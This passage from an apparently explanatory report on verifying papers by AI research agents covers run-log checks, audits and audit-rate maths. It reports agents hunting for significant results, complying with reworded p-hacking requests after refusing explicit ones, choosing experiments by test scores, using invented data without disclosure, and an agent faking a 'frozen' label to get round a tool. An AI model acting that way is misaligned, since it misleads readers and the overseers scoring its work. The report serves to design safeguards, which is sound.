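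1. The third party gives the agent a synthetic file with the same columns as the real records, so that the agent can write and test its script.
2. It runs the finished script on the real records and also makes the scorer's changes, such as shuffling which patients received the drug.
3. It confirms where the records came from and how many patients should be in the file, and logs the file's fingerprint.
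4. Its staff make sure that the output doesn't identify anyone, and then send the results to the scorer, who compares them with the paper.

The main demand is on staff time, especially for reviewing the output, because a table cell with a single patient can reveal that person's diagnosis. A standard script and a fixed list of checks would reduce the work. The third party can confirm that the paper matches the hospital's records, but mistakes in the records would remain.

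The synthetic file can't replace the run on real data. *Clinical trial data transparency should match data access to scientific purpose* (2026) warns against assuming that synthetic data will reproduce a trial's result. In *Privacy-by-Design Approach to Generate Two Virtual Clinical Trials for Multiple Sclerosis* (2025), researchers generated 1,080 synthetic datasets from each of two real trials. The datasets replicated the primary results in 72.5% of cases for one trial and 80.8% for the other. The researchers selected one dataset per trial for release, based partly on how well it matched the published results. Such a file may be useful for teaching or testing code, but its agreement with the paper isn't evidence for the paper's results, because the researchers chose it partly for that agreement.

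If the third party confirms the results, the study should earn the same credit as one with public data. If no suitable third party exists, the scorer should record the data's origin as unverified rather than as a failed check. The data's owner, not the agent, should confirm that the restriction is real. Otherwise, an agent that invented its data could avoid every check in this section by claiming the data were confidential.

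## Checking what was tried and left out of the paper

Suppose the study of teaspoon labels is one of ten that the agent runs. The others test red labels, warning pictures, larger print and six other ideas, and none of the ten ideas changes what shoppers choose. For each study, the agent registers a detailed plan, pays the panel for 600 new shoppers, follows the plan, and keeps the raw data and working code. The chance that at least one of the ten tests is significant at the 5% level is 40%. If the teaspoon study is significant by chance, the agent submits it and never mentions the other nine.

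The plan, code and data of that paper would pass inspection, because nothing in them is false. The paper reports a p-value of 0.046, so a reader will assume that chance alone would produce a result at least that strong in about one study in 22. But in ten studies, chance alone would produce at least one such result 38% of the time. The scorer can correct for this only by knowing that there were ten studies.

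People also leave null results unpublished, but running ten studies takes them far more time and money than running one. Vaccaro argues that the risk of a hidden search depends on how much another attempt costs and how many choices the researcher has. Experiments with human participants leave many choices open but are expensive to repeat. Machine-learning benchmarks have fixed test sets, though rerunning them is cheap. Experiments on AI agents are cheap to repeat and leave many choices open.

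Even a robustness check can be selective. The 2,430 versions of Vaccaro's anchoring test gave conflicting results, but a researcher could pick three models that happened to agree and report that the effect holds across models. The preregistration template in the same paper covers the history of pilot tests, but if an agent fills it in, the scorer has only the agent's account of that history.

### How readily agents search for significance

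In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four coding agents (AI systems that write and run their own programs) simulated data with no real effect. When asked for "one compelling, defensible finding", the agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, compared with 5% for a single honest test. Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 54%, the same as picking the best of about 15 independent tests, and GPT-6.1-Sol's was 88%, the same as picking the best of about 41. The request didn't mention significance, though "compelling" hints at it.

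The agents' behaviour varied on real data. In a well-known dataset on minimum wages, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same analysis. In data on immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, yet it chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. Some agents corrected their p-values for multiple testing, but the correction didn't solve the problem, because they had decided which tests to count after seeing the data.

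Agents sometimes disclose the search. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski gave Claude Code a dataset on 100 people and asked for interesting patterns. Claude Code said that it had compared all pairs of variables and that people with more education had fewer leisure activities per month (p = 0.019). Ten variables would form 45 pairs, and if the tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low about 58% of the time. Readers who know about the search can discount the finding, but a paper could easily omit it.

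Agents may refuse a direct request to cheat but comply when it is reworded. The documentation of *p-hacking-skills*, a software package for measuring searches for significant results, describes an experiment by Asher, Malzahn and colleagues. In 640 sessions, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex analysed data from four published papers with null results. Both refused an explicit request for significant results and called it misconduct. But when asked to find an upper bound on the effect by trying alternative analyses and reporting the most significant one, both wrote programs that ran many analyses and ranked them by significance. Balani and Panda (2026) report in *Reporting Under Pressure* that this inflated results more in study designs that left more choices open.

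Refusals can also vary from one attempt to the next. In *生成AIは研究不正をどこまで拒否するのか*, Kawahara and Iwase (2026) tested how often three chatbots would remove outliers after seeing the results. Claude consistently refused, but ChatGPT complied 30% of the time and Gemini more than 80%. All three complied at least 75% of the time with a request for optional stopping, which means adding data until the result is significant. If a chatbot complies 30% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who asks five times has an 83% chance of getting it to comply at least once.

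An agent can also keep its analysis the same and select which results to report. *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises an experiment in which a prompt that favoured the hypothesis raised the share of supportive verdicts from 10% to 90%. The agent's statistics didn't change, but it chose different results to report.

In their own experiment, Balani and Panda gave the model fixed summaries of results, so it had nothing to select. They varied the instructions and had another language model judge the 480 responses. When they urged the model to search for signs of significance, it still drew the right conclusion in all 60 responses about a well-powered null result or a confounded one. It was wrong in all 30 responses about an underpowered null result, but most of these errors overstated the evidence for no effect. When they told the model to be brutally critical,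 it wrongly cast doubt on a genuine effect in 29 of 30 responses. A platform should therefore avoid telling its own AI auditors to be as harsh as possible.

Even if every run is honest, a developer could run many agents and submit only the most impressive paper. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), 150 Claude Code agents independently tested the same six hypotheses on the same stock-trading data. The agents chose different measures, and their results varied considerably.

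### Choosing experiments by their test scores

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for selection inside two open-source research agents, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task so that the underlying models would not have seen it in training. The agent has to develop a program that learns to accept or reject sequences of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule, which combines several conditions such as "exactly three triangles" and "the fourth symbol is red". Luo and colleagues wrote the rules and generated the data, so they knew how difficult each dataset was and how accurate a program could legitimately be.

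They first checked whether the agents preferred easy benchmarks by asking them to choose four of 20 datasets with random names. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list in 82% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice, regardless of difficulty. The AI Scientist v2 chose from the easiest of five difficulty levels 47% of the time when it could see the best previous score for each dataset, but 18% when it couldn't.

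To detect peeking at the test data, Luo and colleagues randomly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that a program that didn't peek couldn't be expected to exceed 80% or 70% accuracy. They found no peeking by either agent. However, The AI Scientist v2 reported 97% to 100% accuracy in four of its 20 runs, where it had used only part of the supplied data or made up its own, and its papers didn't always disclose this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs and disclosed it in neither.

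Luo and colleagues also gave the agents two equally valid measures of accuracy and arranged the errors so that results looked worse on one of them. They found no deliberate misuse of the measures. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on the order in which the instructions listed them. For one of the measures, listing it first led the agent to use only that measure in all 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 often used both, but sometimes replaced them with measures of its own.

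However, the agents did select experiments by their test scores. Each agent has a built-in step in which a language model compares finished experiments and chooses which to develop or report. Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. An agent that ignored test scores would have made the same choices after the reversal. Each column below covers 200 choices.

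| Chosen experiment | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Some of this shift may be sensible, since a test score far below the validation score can point to a mistake. But researchers reserve test data for a single evaluation of the final method. If an agent picks the experiment with the highest test score, the score in its paper is partly luck.

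Nobody had told the agents to do this, but the selection step had access to the test scores. Luo and colleagues tested only two agents, with models from 2025 or earlier, and newer agents may work differently. A platform can prevent the problem by withholding the test labels from the agent and scoring only the experiment that the agent has chosen.

### What an auditor can find in the logs

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an AI auditor, based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect these faults. For each fault, they prepared 200 projects, 100 with the fault and 100 without. The auditor saw either the paper alone or the paper with the code and run logs. The table gives the share of correct verdicts, the share of projects with the fault that were flagged, and the share of projects without the fault that were wrongly flagged.

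| Fault | Correct, paper alone | Faulty flagged, paper alone | Wrongly flagged, paper alone | Correct, with logs and code | Faulty flagged, with logs and code | Wrongly flagged, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmarks | 57.5% | 67% | 52% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Use of test data in training | 45.5% | 47% | 56% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Misleading measures | 49.0% | 42% | 44% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
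| Selection by test results | 53.5% | 32% | 25% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 47% | 44% | 74.0% | 78% | 30% |

With the paper alone, the auditor was 51% accurate, about the same as a coin toss. Adding the logs and code raised its accuracy to 74%. Its F1 score, which combines the share of faulty projects flagged with the share of flags that were correct, rose from 0.48 to 0.75. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the logs and how much from the code.

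The auditor did worst on selection by test results. If 200 of 1,000 papers had this fault, it would flag 134 of them and 216 of the other 800, so most of its flags would be wrong. About 10% of the 650 papers it passed would still have the fault, compared with 20% of all 1,000. A newer auditor might do better, but a score shouldn't rely on this kind of reading alone.

The logs in this experiment were also unusually trustworthy. The agents had no reason to hide anything from an auditor, and where a fault was rare, Luo and colleagues planted it themselves and changed the logs to match. They warn that their method may not catch faults that never appear in a log. An agent that writes its own log, and whose reward depends on what the log contains, could leave out the nine failed label studies or describe them as software tests.

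### Having the platform keep the log

The platform can instead record the work itself:

1. The agent runs its programs only on the platform's machines and sends every order for survey participants or laboratory work through the platform.
2. For each job, the scheduling system records the account, the study's registration number, the start and end times, the computing used, and the fingerprints of the code, data and output. It also records jobs that crash.
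3. The platform stores these entries in a file that allows additions but no changes. It links them with fingerprints, as the panel can do with shoppers' answers, and sends the latest fingerprint to an outside party every day.
4. When a paper arrives, the scorer retrieves every job and registration from the same developer. The agent has to match each one to a result in the paper or explain why it left the result out.
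5. The scorer compares the paper with the bills for computing, language-model use and data collection.

In the label example, the comparison would give the whole game away:

| Record | Total | Explained by the paper | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans in the registry | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Shoppers paid for | 6,000 | 600 | 5,400 |
| Completed studies in the log | 10 | 1 | 9 |

Comparing the computing time in the log with what the paper reports takes more judgement. Suppose a machine-learning paper reports five training runs of 100 GPU-hours each, but the log shows 2,600 GPU-hours. The reported runs account for 500. If crashes and short trial runs used another 300, the remaining 1,800 would be enough for 18 more full runs. The scorer can look up what ran in those hours and see whether the agent trained the same model with other seeds or was working on another paper.

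Keeping the log adds little work, since computing centres already keep similar records for billing. Most of the work is setting up the system and dealing with disputes about unexplained jobs. The platform can reduce those disputes by requiring the agent to state the purpose of each job before running it, when the agent doesn't yet know whether the result will be worth reporting.

### Counting all registrations

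A registry only helps against selective reporting if someone counts the plans that never led to a paper. Each registration should have a deadline for the agent to report the result or explain why it stopped. The count should cover all registrations by the same developer, because an agent with ten accounts could otherwise register one study under each.

The scorer can then divide the significance threshold by the number of tests, as for a plan with many hypotheses. With ten label studies, the teaspoon result no longer counts as significant. This correction is reasonable for ten attempts to change the same behaviour, but less so for an agent with 1,000 studies of unrelated questions, because each result would need a p-value below 0.00005.

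The scorer can compare such an agent's number of significant results with the number expected by chance. If none of the 1,000 effects were real, about 50 tests would be significant. If the agent found 60 significant results, most of them could be false. If it found 300, chance would probably account for at most about 50, or one in six. This calculation needs the results of all 1,000 tests, including any the agent might leave out of its paper.

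Declared pilots shouldn't count as failed studies. *p-hacking-skills* simulates researchers who test for an effect that doesn't exist and run the main study only if the pilot's p-value is below 0.10. If they report only the main study, the false-positive rate stays at 5%. Adding the pilot data to the main study raises it to 17%, and reporting whichever stage looks better raises it to 58%. An agent can drop ideas after weak pilots without raising its false-positive rate, as long as it keeps the pilot data out of the final test.

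This kind of selection can also make a developer look suspicious for no good reason. The same documentation cites an analysis of 12,621 results from registered clinical trials, in which the share of significant results from industry sponsors rose from 46% in phase II to 71% in phase III. The results didn't cluster just above the significance threshold. The share rose because sponsors had continued with the treatments that did well in phase II.

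### A workflow that others can verify

IdeaHorizon's *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a platform called Agent for Science (AFS), designed to make violations of research rules impossible to record. Its developers had seen agents work around rules in earlier projects. When a tool would not freeze a manuscript, one agent saved the file again with a label marking it as frozen. When a rule required a numerical threshold for a historical question with no measurable quantity, the model made up thresholds of 20 and 30 years.

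AFS does not start an experiment until a frozen preregistration exists, and it compares the experiment's settings with the plan before anything runs. It fingerprints the raw results and recalculates the fingerprints when the project closes. The software, not the language model, counts how many of the planned conditions the project has met. Linked fingerprints protect the record of artifacts, and a separate ledger lists every call to a language model. The manuscript must report refuted hypotheses as refuted and mention withdrawn questions among its limitations.

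The evidence for AFS consists of two completed projects. In one, which took 50 hours and some human help, AFS couldn't reproduce a mechanism and reported it as an open question. In the other, AFS ran unattended and refuted its own preregistered hypothesis by comparing a simulation with an exact solution. These examples show that AFS can include unwelcome results in its manuscripts. Its developers present them as illustrations and report no benchmark, so nobody knows how often the safeguards fail or whether AFS is more reliable than other systems.

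AFS also keeps a separate cost ledger for each project, so a developer could run ten projects, each with a flawless record, and submit only one. Someone outside the project still has to count the projects, and the record should be stored where the developer can't delete it.

### Thousands of analyses in one job

An enormous search may appear in a platform's log as a single short job. One example in *p-hacking-skills* has 25,920 defensible ways to analyse a dataset with no real effect, and a program can run them all in about twelve seconds on six processors. Even with a limit of 60 analyses, a search found a significant result in 33% to 97% of datasets without an effect, depending on the study design. The median time per false positive was about a second or less. Nobody would notice such a short search on a computing bill, so reconciliation works best when each run is expensive.

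A data lock is again the strongest protection. If no new data are available, the scorer can measure how much the search inflated the result by repeating the whole search on datasets without an effect. In the example, the best analysis had a p-value of 0.001, but the same search found a p-value of 0.001 or lower in 64% of 200 datasets without an effect. In a small check on ten more of these datasets, the uncorrected p-value was significant in eight, and the p-value corrected this way was below 0.05 in one.

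This correction requires a record of how the agent searched. Gunsilius and colleagues developed a method that works without one, by running the agent again:

1. Run the agent's final analysis on many random subsets of the data.
2. Separate the subsets in which the p-value is no higher than the reported one from the rest.
3. Give subsets from both groups to fresh copies of the agent, with the original instructions, and record how often the copies choose the same analysis.
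4. Calculate the corrected p-value:

p × a₁ / (p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀)

Here p is the reported p-value, a₁ is the share of copies that choose the same analysis on the favourable subsets, and a₀ is the share that choose it on the others. If the two shares are equal, the p-value stays the same. If the label study has a p-value of 0.046 and the shares are 60% and 30%, the corrected value is 0.088, which is no longer significant.

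In simulations, this method brought the false-positive rate close to 5%. In some experiments, the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the computer took to run it, so the method can require a lot of computing. It also assumes that the agent describes its analysis truthfully, which Gunsilius and colleagues call "Trust your agent". An agent under pressure to score well may not be truthful, and could behave differently if it recognised a rerun. The method covers only the choice of analysis within one dataset, so it wouldn't reveal the nine unpublished label studies.

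### Long and confidential logs

Full logs can be too long for anyone to read. The AFS developers describe projects that use hundreds of millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If 90% of a 200-million-token log is repeated text, a person reading the rest at 250 words a minute would need about 1,000 hours. Scorers should start with the counts and bills, which a program can compare in seconds, and read only the parts of the log that concern unexplained jobs. They can also read a random sample of complete logs to find problems that the counts miss.

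Some developers will object to releasing a log because it could reveal unpublished ideas, trade secrets or patients' data. The scorer doesn't need most of that information, so the platform can release the number of studies, their test results and the computing they used, and let an independent auditor inspect the rest under a confidentiality agreement. Developers could also ask for a delay before failed studies become public. A competitor might still learn something from the totals, but a developer that refuses to release even those should get no credit for complete reporting.

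### Work done elsewhere

The developer could also run all ten label studies on its own machines, hire the survey panel directly, and bring only the teaspoon study to the platform. The log would then show one study with no failed attempts. The panel can reveal the other orders if it agrees to report all its work for that developer, but the developer may have used several panels.

For important claims, the platform can order the final data collection itself, which makes the hidden studies of little use to the developer.

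An agent's overall record can also reveal that it left out null results. Even if every hypothesis is true, studies with 80% power should produce a null result about one time in five. The chance that 20 such studies are all significant is about 1%. A scorer can do this calculation from the papers alone, wherever the agent did the work. The calculation can't identify which papers are misleading, and an agent could avoid suspicion by submitting an occasional null result.

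## Combining the checks into a score

An agent can counterfeit one artifact and leave the others genuine, so the plan, code, data and run log each need their own check.

| Artifact | Cue | Counterfeit | Check | Who must hold the record | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preregistration | A link to a dated plan | A plan written after the results, or one that permits many analyses | Release the data only after registration, count the analyses the plan permits, and compare the paper with it | A public registry for the plan, and an archive, survey panel or platform for the data | Whether the design suits the claim, and what the agent already knew about a public dataset |
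| Code | A link to a repository | A script that prints stored numbers or uses a different method | Run it on a clean machine with altered data and new seeds, and compare it with the paper | The platform, which copies the files at submission | Mistakes that reproduce exactly |
| Data | A download link | Invented rows, or real data with some cases removed | Compare the file with the supplier's copy, contact some of the participants, or repeat some measurements | The survey panel, laboratory or data owner | A dishonest supplier or a biased sample |
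| Run log | An attached log | A log without the failed studies | Compare it with registrations, bills and orders for data | The platform's scheduling system | Work done elsewhere, and huge searches within one short job |

The scorer then needs a rule that turns the results into a number. Skipping the checks and training a model to predict replication from the cues would take much less work, and several groups have tried something close to that.

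### Predicting replication by machine

Three teams in the SCORE programme built automated methods for predicting replication. Researchers at Pennsylvania State University, TwoSix Technologies and the University of Southern California led the teams, according to the Center for Open Science. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes three such systems. The systems' techniques included artificial prediction markets, in which programs bet on whether a claim would replicate, and models based on features that people can interpret.

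The systems' scores matched the distribution of human experts' judgments modestly well, but failed to separate claims that replicated from claims that didn't. Rajtmajer and colleagues had few replication outcomes and designed the systems to predict the experts' assessments, which may explain part of the failure. The experts did better, and *Collection of Papers Reporting SCORE Outcomes* (2026), a notice from the Population Association of America, calls them reasonably accurate.

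The Center for Open Science then ran a public competition, the *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025). Teams could use any automated method and received results from earlier replication projects as training data. For each new claim, they received its text, details of the article and, where available, the effect size and p-value. They had to estimate the probability that the claim would replicate.

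The organisers graded the predictions with the Brier score:

(1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of claims, fᵢ is the predicted probability for claim i, and oᵢ is 1 if the claim replicated and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who answers 0.5 every time scores exactly 0.25 without reading anything, and someone who picks numbers at random between 0 and 1 scores about 0.33 on average.

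| Round | Claims | Claims that replicated | Teams | Teams whose best entry beat 0.25 | Replication rate, highest-rated fifth | Replication rate, lowest-rated fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 52% | 10 | 0 | 4 points above the lowest-rated fifth | |
| 2 | 130 | 55% | 15 | 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 46% | 15 | 8 | 61% | 29% |

Before the second round, teams received the first round's outcomes as extra training data. *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a preprint on the first two rounds, reports that median accuracy rose from 51% to 63%. Median AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random claim that replicated above a random one that did not, rose from 0.53 to 0.66. The Center for Open Science wants models to score consistently below 0.20 before it considers automated prediction a viable way to evaluate research.

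Being in the highest-rated fifth had a likelihood ratio of about 2.9 in the second round and 1.8 in the third. Both ratios are better than most single cues can offer, but the drop calls for caution. The first two rounds used claims from SCORE, whereas the third used claims from a different project on health behaviour. The Center for Open Science reports that claims with the highest predicted probabilities replicated much less often than the models predicted. It suggests that the models had adapted to the higher replication rates of the earlier rounds, but cautions that 41 claims are too few for strong conclusions.

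No round tested a model on papers written to get a high score from it. The papers in SCORE date from 2009 to 2018, so their authors could not have tailored them to a competition that began in 2025. The third round also used existing claims by human researchers.

A research agent would write its papers to suit the predictor, and it controls nearly all the information the competing models were given. Suppose a model has learned that claims with a p-value of 0.001 replicate more often than claims with a p-value of 0.046. An agent that invents its results can report 0.001 as easily as 0.046, so the model's accuracy on old papers would be weak evidence of its accuracy on the agent's papers.

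A theorem about a simplified version of this problem supports leaving raw cues out of the score. In *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020) studied agencies that allocate resources partly on the basis of what applicants report about themselves. They proved that, without audits, a fixed scoring rule removes every incentive to lie only if it ignores the self-reported information. A platform can still use a predictor when the agent gains nothing from the prediction, for instance to plan its budget for replications. If the prediction affects the agent's reward, the predictor should receive only verified features.

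### Gaming a feature and improving the outcome

Estornell and colleagues' work belongs to strategic classification, the study of scoring rules for people who know the rule and adapt to it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between a Jury, which publishes a rule, and a Contestant, which may then change its features at a cost. The Contestant changes them whenever acceptance is worth more than the change costs.

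For example, a school may notice that pupils from homes with many books do better. If it admits pupils on that basis, parents can fill an attic with unread books. Keeping the rule secret is a weak defence, because people can often work it out from the school's decisions.

Sometimes the school can solve the problem by asking for more books. If it asks for 1,000 instead of 100, buying them may cost more than a place is worth, while families who love reading may already own that many. This doesn't work for a preregistration link, because a paper either has one or doesn't, and a fake plan costs about a dollar. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) find in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* that audits are most valuable for signals of this kind, which are informative among honest people, cheap to imitate and limited in range.

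Adapting to a rule isn't always bad. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, distinguish gaming from improvement by what happens to the quality the rule is meant to measure:

improvement = E[Y after people adapt] − E[Y before]

Y is that quality, such as whether a claim would replicate, and E means the average. A rule encourages improvement if the difference is positive and gaming otherwise.

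Miller and colleagues give the example of a company that hires programmers partly for their contributions to open-source software. If contributing makes people better programmers, the rule improves the applicants. If good programmers merely tend to contribute more, it leads to more contributions but not better programmers. Contributions and skill would be correlated in either case. Similarly, preregistered findings could hold up because careful researchers are more likely to preregister or because preregistration constrains what researchers do. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a rule that encourages improvement requires solving a problem of cause and effect.

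A feature can still be useful even if it doesn't cause quality. Miller and colleagues show that people may improve even under a rule that rewards only a by-product of quality, if real improvement is the easiest way to obtain the by-product. For example, if the easiest way to pass the code check is to keep the whole analysis in order, the agent will probably make fewer mistakes, even though a script that regenerates every table from the raw data doesn't make a claim true. The scorer should therefore try to make fake preregistrations, code and data harder to produce than real ones.

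An example by Ebrahimi and Franceschetti shows how an audit can do this. A loan applicant can qualify by earning a credential, which takes 0.6 units of effort, or by faking a report of assets, which takes 0.2. Getting caught carries a penalty of 2 units. If the lender detects 5% of fakes, the effort and expected penalty of faking total 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant fakes. If it detects 40%, the total is 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential. The asset report also becomes informative again, so the lender can put it back into the score.

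### Points, gates and audits

The simplest score gives points for each artifact. Suppose a paper can earn 15 points for each of the four artifacts and up to 40 for the importance of its result. An honest study with all four artifacts and a modest result gets 60 + 20 = 80 points. Another agent invents its data, so it can report a result striking enough to get all 40 points for importance. Even if the scorer detects this and withholds the 15 points for data, that paper gets 45 + 40 = 85 points and ranks above the honest study.

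Adding up points for each check doesn't work because good marks in one category can make up for fraud in another. If a paper must instead pass every check before its other merits count, a fabricated study gets no credit. An honest study is scored on the strength of its result, with no extra credit for documenting its repository beyond an adequate standard.

A single false alarm at a gate can exclude a good paper. If each of four checks wrongly fails 5% of honest papers, and the errors are independent, 81% of honest papers will pass all four. Gates therefore suit checks that rarely make mistakes and that produce evidence the agent can respond to, such as a registration date later than the first interview, or a script that doesn't produce the number in the paper. The agent should be able to run these checks before submission and appeal afterwards.

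Other checks are too unreliable to use as gates. An AI auditor that read run logs and code was right only 74% of the time, and the AI reanalyses by Holtdirk and colleagues often missed the published effect size. The scorer can use checks like these to decide where to look more closely, but shouldn't exclude a paper because of them.

If a feature can't be checked, as with confidential data that no third party can inspect, the paper can stay in the assessment without credit for that feature. An unverified feature must never score better than a verified one, or agents will choose studies that nobody can check.

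Some checks are reliable but take too much work to run on every paper, such as contacting shoppers, repeating measurements or reading a complete log. A platform can use them in random audits and penalize papers that fail. Estornell and colleagues found that, when everyone above a threshold gets the reward, the best policy is to give every applicant who could have gained from lying the same chance of an audit. If some lies were less likely to be audited, applicants would switch to those. The exceptions are that the auditor should always check a report that can't be true and never check one that must be true.

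A platform should investigate every clear contradiction, such as a paper reporting more participants than the panel recorded, and choose the rest of its audits at random from the papers that would earn a reward. It should publish the share of papers it audits but not which ones it will choose.

### How many papers to audit

Suppose an agent receives the same reward, R, for an honest paper and an undetected counterfeit. Counterfeiting saves the agent effort c. The platform audits a share p of papers, and an audit detects a counterfeit with probability d. If a counterfeit is detected, the agent loses the reward and incurs a penalty, F.

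1. An agent that counterfeits gains c for certain.
2. With probability p × d, it loses R and also pays F, so its expected loss is p·d·(R + F).
3. Honesty pays when the expected loss is greater than the gain:

p·d·(R + F) > c

With a reward of 10, a penalty of 10, a saving of 3 and a detection rate of 70%, p must exceed 3/(0.7 × 20), or about 21%. The table shows how this minimum changes with the penalty and the detection rate.

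| Penalty | Detection rate | Share of papers to audit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | More than 21% |
| 0 | 70% | More than 43% |
| 10 | 35% | More than 43% |
| 40 | 70% | More than 9% |
| 0 | 30% | No share is enough |

In the last row, the platform withholds the reward when it detects a counterfeit but adds no further penalty. Even if the platform audits every paper, the agent's expected loss is 0.3 × 10 = 3, which is no more than the agent saves by counterfeiting.

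The calculation assumes that honest work would have earned the same reward, which is often untrue. If the honest label study finds no effect and null results earn only 2 points, an agent that fakes a positive result gains 8 points of reward as well as 3 of effort. The platform would then have to audit more than 11/14, or 79%, of papers. If null results from a sound design earned the same 10 points, 21% would again be enough. A platform can therefore audit far fewer papers if it fixes the reward before anyone knows the result, as registered reports do.

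Competitions for a fixed number of places can be similarly demanding. Estornell and colleagues show that lying doesn't pay if

(1 + F) × B/k ≥ 1

where k is the number of places, B is the number of audits, and F is the penalty measured in units of a place's value. The audits in their model always detect a lie. With 100 places and a penalty equal to the value of one place, 50 audits are enough even for an agent that would otherwise win nothing.

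The effort saved by cheating also differs between artifacts. If inventing data saves 8 points' worth of effort and writing the plan late saves 1, the required audit rates are 57% and 7%, with the same penalty and detection rate as before. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti point out that an agent with several ways to cheat stops only when none of them benefits it, so auditing data heavily does little good if the agent can gain from a false log instead. Dividing a limited number of audits optimally can be computationally very hard when there are many ways to cheat, but it is manageable for four artifacts.

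### False alarms and severe penalties

The table suggests that a platform could save money by auditing few papers and punishing counterfeits severely. But audits sometimes accuse honest agents. If an audit wrongly fails an honest paper with probability a, honest agents also face an expected loss, and the condition becomes

p·(d − a)·(R + F) > c

With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the share of papers that must be audited rises from 21% to 25%. Auditing 25% means that one honest paper in 40 loses 20 points. If the penalty were 90 instead of 10, auditing 5% would be enough, and one honest paper in 200 would lose 100 points. The average loss per honest paper is half a point in both cases, but the larger penalty concentrates it on far fewer agents.

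Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that an organisation prefers severe penalties and few audits if it doesn't bear the harm of false accusations. When they include that harm, the best policy has more audits and milder penalties. They also find that once there are enough audits to deter cheating, more audits only do harm, because every further accusation is against someone honest. If the expected loss becomes too large, honest applicants stop applying.

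Rare penalties may also work poorly in training. If the platform audits 5% of papers and detects 70% of the counterfeits among them, an agent that submits 20 counterfeits has a 49% chance of never being caught. With a 25% audit rate, the chance is 2%. An agent in training learns from the rewards it receives, so it may learn to counterfeit before its first penalty.

### What a simulation of laboratory audits found

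Nobody has tested such a scheme on research agents, but Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018) simulated one for human laboratories in *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research*. In their model, 100 laboratories compete by publishing positive results. Those that put less effort into each study publish more, make more false claims and are more likely to produce successors with the same habits. Without audits, false-positive rates rose sharply in all but 0.2% of the simulations.

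Auditing 1.35% of papers prevented this in 71% of the simulations, and auditing 1.94% prevented it in 95%. Barnett and colleagues estimated that the higher rate would cost $169 per published paper. Random errors of up to roughly 20% in the auditors' counts of false positives did not worsen the results.

These shares are far below 21% partly because each audit covered the whole record of a laboratory with at least 50 papers. When laboratories with 25 papers were also eligible, the audits prevented the decline in 40% of the simulations instead of 71%. A platform could likewise audit a developer's entire record instead of single papers, which would also help it find unreported studies.

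A more serious limitation is that the simulation assumed audited laboratories, and others connected to them, would work more carefully afterwards. Without this assumption, the audits had almost no effect. They also failed when the laboratories were making little effort at the start. A platform should therefore begin its audits before counterfeiting becomes common.

### Checking the flagged papers again

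A platform can use automatic checks alongside audits. Suppose it receives 1,000 papers, 200 of them with a counterfeit artifact, and runs an automatic check that correctly classifies 75% of the papers in each group. The check flags 150 of the 200 papers with counterfeits and 200 of the other 800, so only 150 of the 350 flags, or 43%, are correct.

The platform could run a slower check on the flagged papers instead of rejecting them all. If this second check is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent of the first check's, it confirms 135 of the 150 counterfeits and clears 180 of the 200 honest papers.

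| Procedure | Counterfeits rejected | Honest papers rejected | Rejections that are correct | Counterfeits among accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check only | 150 | 200 | 43% | 50 of 650 (7.7%) |
| Slow check on flagged papers | 135 | 20 | 87% | 65 of 845 (7.7%) |
| Slow check on all papers | 180 | 80 | 69% | 20 of 740 (2.7%) |

The slow second check saves 180 honest papers from rejection. However, the share of counterfeits among the accepted papers stays the same, because the slow check isn't run on the 50 counterfeits that the fast check missed, and it wrongly clears another 15. At $365 per paper, a typical cost of reproducing an economics study by hand, checking the 350 flagged papers costs about $128,000, compared with $365,000 for all 1,000.

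This procedure should deter agents from counterfeiting at first. It detects 67.5% of counterfeits, so with a reward and penalty of 10 points each, a counterfeit loses 13.5 points on average and saves only 3. But an agent that receives feedback will learn which counterfeits the fast check misses. If the fast check eventually flags only 10% of them, the overall detection rate falls to 9% and the expected loss to 1.8 points, which is less than the 3 points saved by counterfeiting.

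The platform can prevent this by sending some unflagged papers to the slow check at random. Leaving false alarms aside, if it sends a share q of them, the expected loss is

20 × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × q × 0.9) = 1.8 + 16.2q

The loss exceeds 3 points once q is above 7.4%. The random sample also shows how many counterfeits the fast check is missing.

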